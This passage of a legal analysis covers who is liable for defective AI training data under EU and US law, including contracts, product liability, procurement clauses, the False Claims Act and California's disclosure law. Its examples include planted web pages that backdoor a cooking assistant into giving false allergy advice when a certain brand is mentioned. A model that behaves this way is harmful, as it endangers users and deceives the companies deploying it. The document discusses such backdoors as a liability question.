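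The duty also doesn't apply to tools, services, processes and components, other than general-purpose models, that a supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who publishes an open dataset gives the provider no warranty, and because of this exemption doesn't owe it a written agreement either. The provider's duties remain the same, so it has to investigate the data without help.

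### How far up the supply chain the duty reaches

Read literally, Article 25(4) would require the supermarket to sign an agreement with every company whose product ends up in its recruitment tool. Those might include the developer, the curator and the provider of a search engine the tool queries while it runs. Some would probably be beyond the supermarket's accountability horizon.

Schnurr recommends a narrower reading. Each company would deal with its immediate supplier, and that supplier would get whatever it needed from its own suppliers. A recital in the Act supports this, since it refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". The approach uses contracts that already exist, but it depends on flow-down clauses, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely addresses agreements further upstream.

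On this reading, Article 25(4) would seldom apply to a curator. The curator in the bread example sells to the developer of a general chatbot, so it has no contract with the provider of any high-risk system and would owe the supermarket nothing under the article. The duty would matter mainly when a company trains its own recruitment or credit-scoring model on data it has bought. Schnurr's paper had support or input from members of the think tank CERRE, including Apple and Microsoft, and a narrow duty would suit companies that supply AI to thousands of customers. The practical argument for a narrow duty is still strong, because nobody can sign a contract with a supplier they can't identify.

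Schnurr argues that where the duty does apply, the parties can't waive it but can settle the details. A supplier could refuse a request that doesn't relate to one of the provider's legal obligations. Schnurr also suggests that very sensitive information, such as how a supplier sourced its data, might go to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer. That would protect trade secrets, but a customer tracing poisoned data needs this information.

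No provider has to sign these agreements yet, because an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). A three-year supply contract signed today will still be running when the rules for standalone systems start to apply.

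Customers may demand the paperwork sooner, including from suppliers outside Europe. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* describes how EU companies pass the Act's requirements to African suppliers through questionnaires, warranties, audit clauses and indemnities. For example, a European bank could refuse to buy credit scores calculated in Lagos without evidence about the data, even if the Act did not apply directly to the Nigerian company. A supplier that also accepts an indemnity could owe more under the contract than under the Act.

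### Parliament's ban on unfair terms

In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act that would have limited unfair terms in contracts for tools, services, components and processes used in high-risk systems. Under its draft Article 28a, an unfair term would not have bound a start-up or a small or medium-sized company if the other side had imposed it unilaterally. Unfair terms would have included those that excluded liability for deliberate acts or gross negligence and those that shifted the Act's fines onto the smaller company.

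The final EU AI Act omitted the ban. It lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, publish voluntary model terms for agreements between providers and suppliers. Lawyers have also written their own terms. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) includes a specimen clause for a company that the law treats as a provider.

The EU's Data Act does contain a similar ban. It covers contracts between businesses for access to data or its use, signed after 12 September 2025, and protects companies of any size. A term that one side imposes is unfair if it excludes that side's liability for deliberate acts or gross negligence. Suppose a curator knows that somebody has planted text in its dataset, and sells the dataset to a start-up on fixed terms that disclaim all liability. The disclaimer would not bind the start-up if the start-up had tried to negotiate it, but a start-up that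 just clicked "accept" may have no protection.

The Data Act's ban can help with all four defects because it depends on how the seller behaved rather than on what is wrong with the data. But it doesn't give the buyer a warranty that the seller never offered.

### What developers must publish

The developer of a general-purpose model has duties under Article 53 of the EU AI Act even if nobody uses the model for anything high-risk. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

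Open-source developers also have these two duties. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act excuses them only from preparing technical documentation and from giving information to companies that build on the model. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that foreign open-source developers need not appoint a representative in the EU. None of these exemptions applies to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

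EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right. A website can do this in a form that software can read, such as a robots.txt file. A developer's copyright policy must cover these opt-outs, and the developer must identify and comply with them. A contract that makes a curator responsible for opt-outs doesn't relieve the developer of that duty.

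Developers write the public summary using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. They name the large public datasets they used and list the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content (the top 10%, or fewer for small companies). They can describe licensed private datasets in general terms. An owner who recognizes a dataset in the summary has a lead, as the authors suing Apple did when they read that the company had used RedPajama. The baker would learn less, because a small recipe site is unlikely to be among the top domains.

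The template also includes a question about how the developer removed illegal content. A developer can answer by naming a filter, without stating how many abuse images the filter found or missed. It has no similar question about poisoned or hazardous data.

### Third-party datasets in the code of practice

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 53. Independent experts drafted the code in several rounds, and its treatment of third-party datasets weakened each time it changed.

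The first draft of the code, in November 2024, would have had developers carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset, and encouraged them to ask how the supplier had dealt with opt-outs. By the third draft, in March 2025, developers only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler that collected the data had followed robots.txt. The final code, published in July 2025, has no separate duty to check datasets collected by others.

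The final code's crawling rules cover developers that run their own crawlers or have somebody crawl for them. These developers must respect robots.txt and avoid websites that authorities have identified as persistent pirates. A company that commissions a crawl is therefore responsible for how the contractor does it, but these rules don't make a company responsible for how a finished dataset it downloads was collected. For example, a developer that obtained Bibliotik's books through RedPajama would not break the crawling rules, although someone who scraped Bibliotik directly might break the code.

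Omitting the due diligence requirement does not make the copying lawful, and Article 53 still requires a policy that covers copyright law as a whole. But due diligence would have taken little effort compared with the harm it could prevent. A developer that had to ask about RedPajama's sources would have found Books3 on the dataset's own page. However, a small developer using hundreds of public datasets might spend months asking volunteers questions they can't answer.

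The code goes further for models with systemic risk. Their developers must assess and reduce risks that include help with biological weapons, and the code lists filtering the training data as one possible measure. The duty to reduce these risks comes from Article 55 of the Act and is the closest EU law comes to regulating hazardous training data. The developer is responsible for meeting this duty, but can leave the data in and choose another safeguard.

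The July amendment added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, reports that the Act has prohibited companies from selling or using such systems since 2 December 2026. The ban concerns what a system produces, but criminal law would still apply to a developer that keeps abuse images in its dataset, even if its system generates none.

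### Injuries and defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people a claim that no contract can take away. National laws implementing it will apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly includes software, and claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose an attacker plants web pages that teach the model to call almond flour safe for people with nut allergies whenever a question mentions a certain brand. A shopper follows the cooking assistant's advice and is hospitalized. The supermarket's terms of use disclaim liability for the assistant's answers. If the assistant is a defective product, the shopper can ignore that term. The supermarket would be liable as the manufacturer of an assistant sold under its name, and the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. The shopper could claim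 the full amount from either company.

The attacker's involvement wouldn't reduce what the shopper receives. The shopper also might not have to trace the backdoor to particular pages. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the shopper shows that a defect probably caused the injury, the court must presume that it did. A developer that sues its data supplier for breach of contract doesn't get this presumption.

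The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so it doesn't cover the $4 million a supermarket loses when a poisoned model issues refund codes. It also doesn't cover copyright infringement or breaches of privacy, so it doesn't help the baker or a child whose picture is in a dataset.

Liability for hazardous data is less certain. People who caught a disease that someone made with a model's help would have to show that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) points out that courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Misuse by a terrorist is arguably foreseeable if the developer's own safety tests look for it. A developer could argue that nobody could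 have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may exclude this defence. The defence would be stronger for a hidden backdoor than for knowledge of virology, which developers already test for.

### Is a training dataset a component?

The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the final product defective. The directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item, raw material or related service integrated into or connected with a product. If a training dataset meets this definition, the shopper could sue the curator directly, and the curator's "as is" clause would not protect it against the claim.

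The words "intangible" and "raw material" favour the shopper, as does one of the directive's examples of a related service, a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If the traffic data is wrong and the car drives into a closed tunnel, the data supplier may be liable. A company that supplies live allergy warnings to the cooking assistant would be in much the same position.

Training data is different because the finished model can run without it. The curator would compare the dataset to a cookbook that a baker read years ago, while the shopper would compare it to flour, which is in the bread even though no customer can see it. The flour comparison works better for a planted phrase that still controls what the model does than for one harmless article among billions, whose effect on the model nobody could identify.

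The curator's best argument is that the directive treats information differently from products. A recital excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of printed advice in *Krone* (2021), under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes, to relieve pain, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

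A file of recipes sold for training looks more like that newspaper than like an engine part. The developer might try the same argument about the assistant's answers, but it is weaker there because the new directive covers software, and this software's function is to produce answers. No court has yet decided either question. Under the directive's present wording, a live data feed is probably a component and an ordinary collection of articles probably isn't. A fixed training set might be one if it contains planted text that still controls the model's behaviour.

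Even if a dataset counts, its curator isn't liable if the defect resulted from the design of the final product or from the manufacturer's instructions. The supplier of the clean number lists in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, for example, could blame the developer for mixing them with suspect ones. A firm like LegalEase that wrote its data to order could point to the buyer's instructions. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and a volunteer curator would argue that the exemption should cover a free dataset too.

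Contracts can still affect how the companies divide the loss among themselves. A developer that pays the shopper can seek reimbursement from a curator that is also liable, subject to national law and any cap in their contract. The directive specifically recognises agreements in which a manufacturer waives this claim against a small software company.

### Terms for public buyers in Europe

Governments can also obtain promises from suppliers by making them a condition of purchase. A community of public buyers backed by the European Commission published model clauses for AI in 2023 and updated them in March 2025. One version covers high-risk systems, and a lighter one covers the rest. A city buying software to detect benefit fraud, for example, can attach the clauses to its contract.

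The high-risk version of the clauses turns the AI Act's data rules into promises to the buyer. The supplier must make sure that the training, validation and test data suit the system's purpose, examine the data for bias, and document how the data was collected and labelled. The clauses also follow the Act on cybersecurity, so they cover data poisoning. The supplier indemnifies the public body against claims that data from the supplier or a third party infringed intellectual property or privacy rights, while the public body takes responsibility for its own data. The privacy indemnity goes further than the commercial indemnities that large AI companies offer.

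The model clauses leave general liability to the main contract, and a low liability cap in that contract could make the promises in the clauses nearly worthless. The clauses are also voluntary, so a small town that wants a popular AI product may have to accept the vendor's own terms. They don't require suppliers to say whether the training data is hazardous.

### The US government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchases for much of the US government. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, GSA's AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that a user accepts with a click. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations. The clause remains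 policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking.

The clause mainly protects data that officials type into a language model and the answers they receive. Its two earlier drafts covered more companies. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) warned that the June draft still made contractors responsible for AI companies that had no government contract and might not know they were supporting one. PSC (2026), a trade association of federal contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

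GSA largely accepted that argument. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract. A curator whose dataset was used to train the model two years earlier never handles that government data, so the flow-down clause doesn't apply to the curator. The company that signs with the government must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors and collect attestations from them, and it remains responsible for compliance whatever they promised.

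The terms address training data indirectly. Pullin and colleagues note that the June draft listed the selection of training data among the ways a contractor might introduce ideological bias, and required contractors to "ensure" that their models were unbiased. The final version requires only "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that gives accurate answers. A developer that knowingly left planted falsehoods in its data would struggle to meet even this standard, but one that never looked for them could argue that its efforts were reasonable.

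The government can run its own tests for truthfulness and safety, and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. A backdoor present in the model from the start may not count as a change, so a contractor might argue that it need not report one under this provision. If the government ends an order because of a breach, the contractor's share of the cost of removing the system can't exceed 25% of the order's value.

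The clause gives developers a small incentive to publish their data. Contractors don't have to pass its rules on foreign control down to a "fully open" model, whose training data anyone can inspect. Models with public weights but undisclosed data get no such exception, according to Will. However, the exception covers only the rules on foreign control, and publishing a dataset could attract lawsuits from the people who own its contents.

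Agencies can ask for more information before they buy. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) describes a White House budget office memo under which vendors summarize the training process and the risks they have identified. An agency may request details of pre-training if its planned use justifies them. Neither the memo nor the clause requires a vendor to warrant that its training data is lawful or has not been poisoned.

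### Lying to a government buyer

A supplier that makes a false attestation to the US government can owe far more than its contract provides for. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to make one, owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it matters to the government's decision to pay.

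The Justice Department already uses the False Claims Act against false statements about cybersecurity. In 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 for its security controls, close to the maximum of 110. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was minus 142, but MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million to settle in 2025. A contractor that certifies that its training data has passed a poisoning test could face a similar case if nobody ran the test.

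The Act also applies to parties that did not sign the government contract. Suppose a curator sells a developer a dataset for $200,000 and falsely certifies that it tested every file, knowing that the developer will give the certificate to a federal agency. The agency pays the developer $2 million for an assistant that turns out to have a backdoor and be worthless. The curator has no contract with the agency, and its liability to the developer is capped at $200,000, but it could owe the government $6 million for causing a false claim. A developer that honestly believed the certificate and wasn't reckless would not be liable under the Act, though the agency could still sue it for breach of contract.

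Whistleblowers make such lies easier to discover. They can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. An engineer at the curator who knows the tests never took place could earn more than several years' salary by reporting it. A private buyer has to rely on an audit clause instead.

In principle, the False Claims Act can apply to all four defects, including hazardous data if a supplier lies about having removed it. But the Act doesn't punish true statements, so it would not apply to a supplier that never tested its data and signed the security agencies' voluntary certificate, which covers only "known" compromised data.

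### California's disclosure law

California requires no promises between companies. Its law on training-data transparency, AB 2013, has since January 2026 required developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. It covers systems released or substantially modified since 2022 that the public in California can use, whether free or paid. Developers must give:

- a summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners;
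- the types and approximate number of data points;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- when the data was collected, and how the developer cleaned or changed it.

The law also counts a company as a developer if it substantially modifies a system for public use, which can include fine-tuning. If the supermarket fine-tunes its cooking assistant on its own recipe cards and offers it to Californian shoppers, it may have to publish a description too. It can't avoid this by making the original developer responsible in their contract, but it may need the contract to get the information.

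The disclosure helps mainly with missing rights to data. A publisher can learn that a developer used copyrighted books, and perhaps which collection they came from. The law doesn't specifically require developers to disclose abuse images, poisoned text or dangerous research, although they might mention these when describing how they cleaned the data. It also allows a "high-level summary", which could be too vague to identify a single book. xAI challenged the law in federal court in December 2025, arguing that it would force developers to reveal trade secrets. A detailed list of sources may well help competitors, but it would also let rights holders check claims that they now have to sue to pursue.

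AB 2013 sets no specific penalty, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026), would have a federal commission set disclosure rules covering the sources of training data and how developers collect and govern it.
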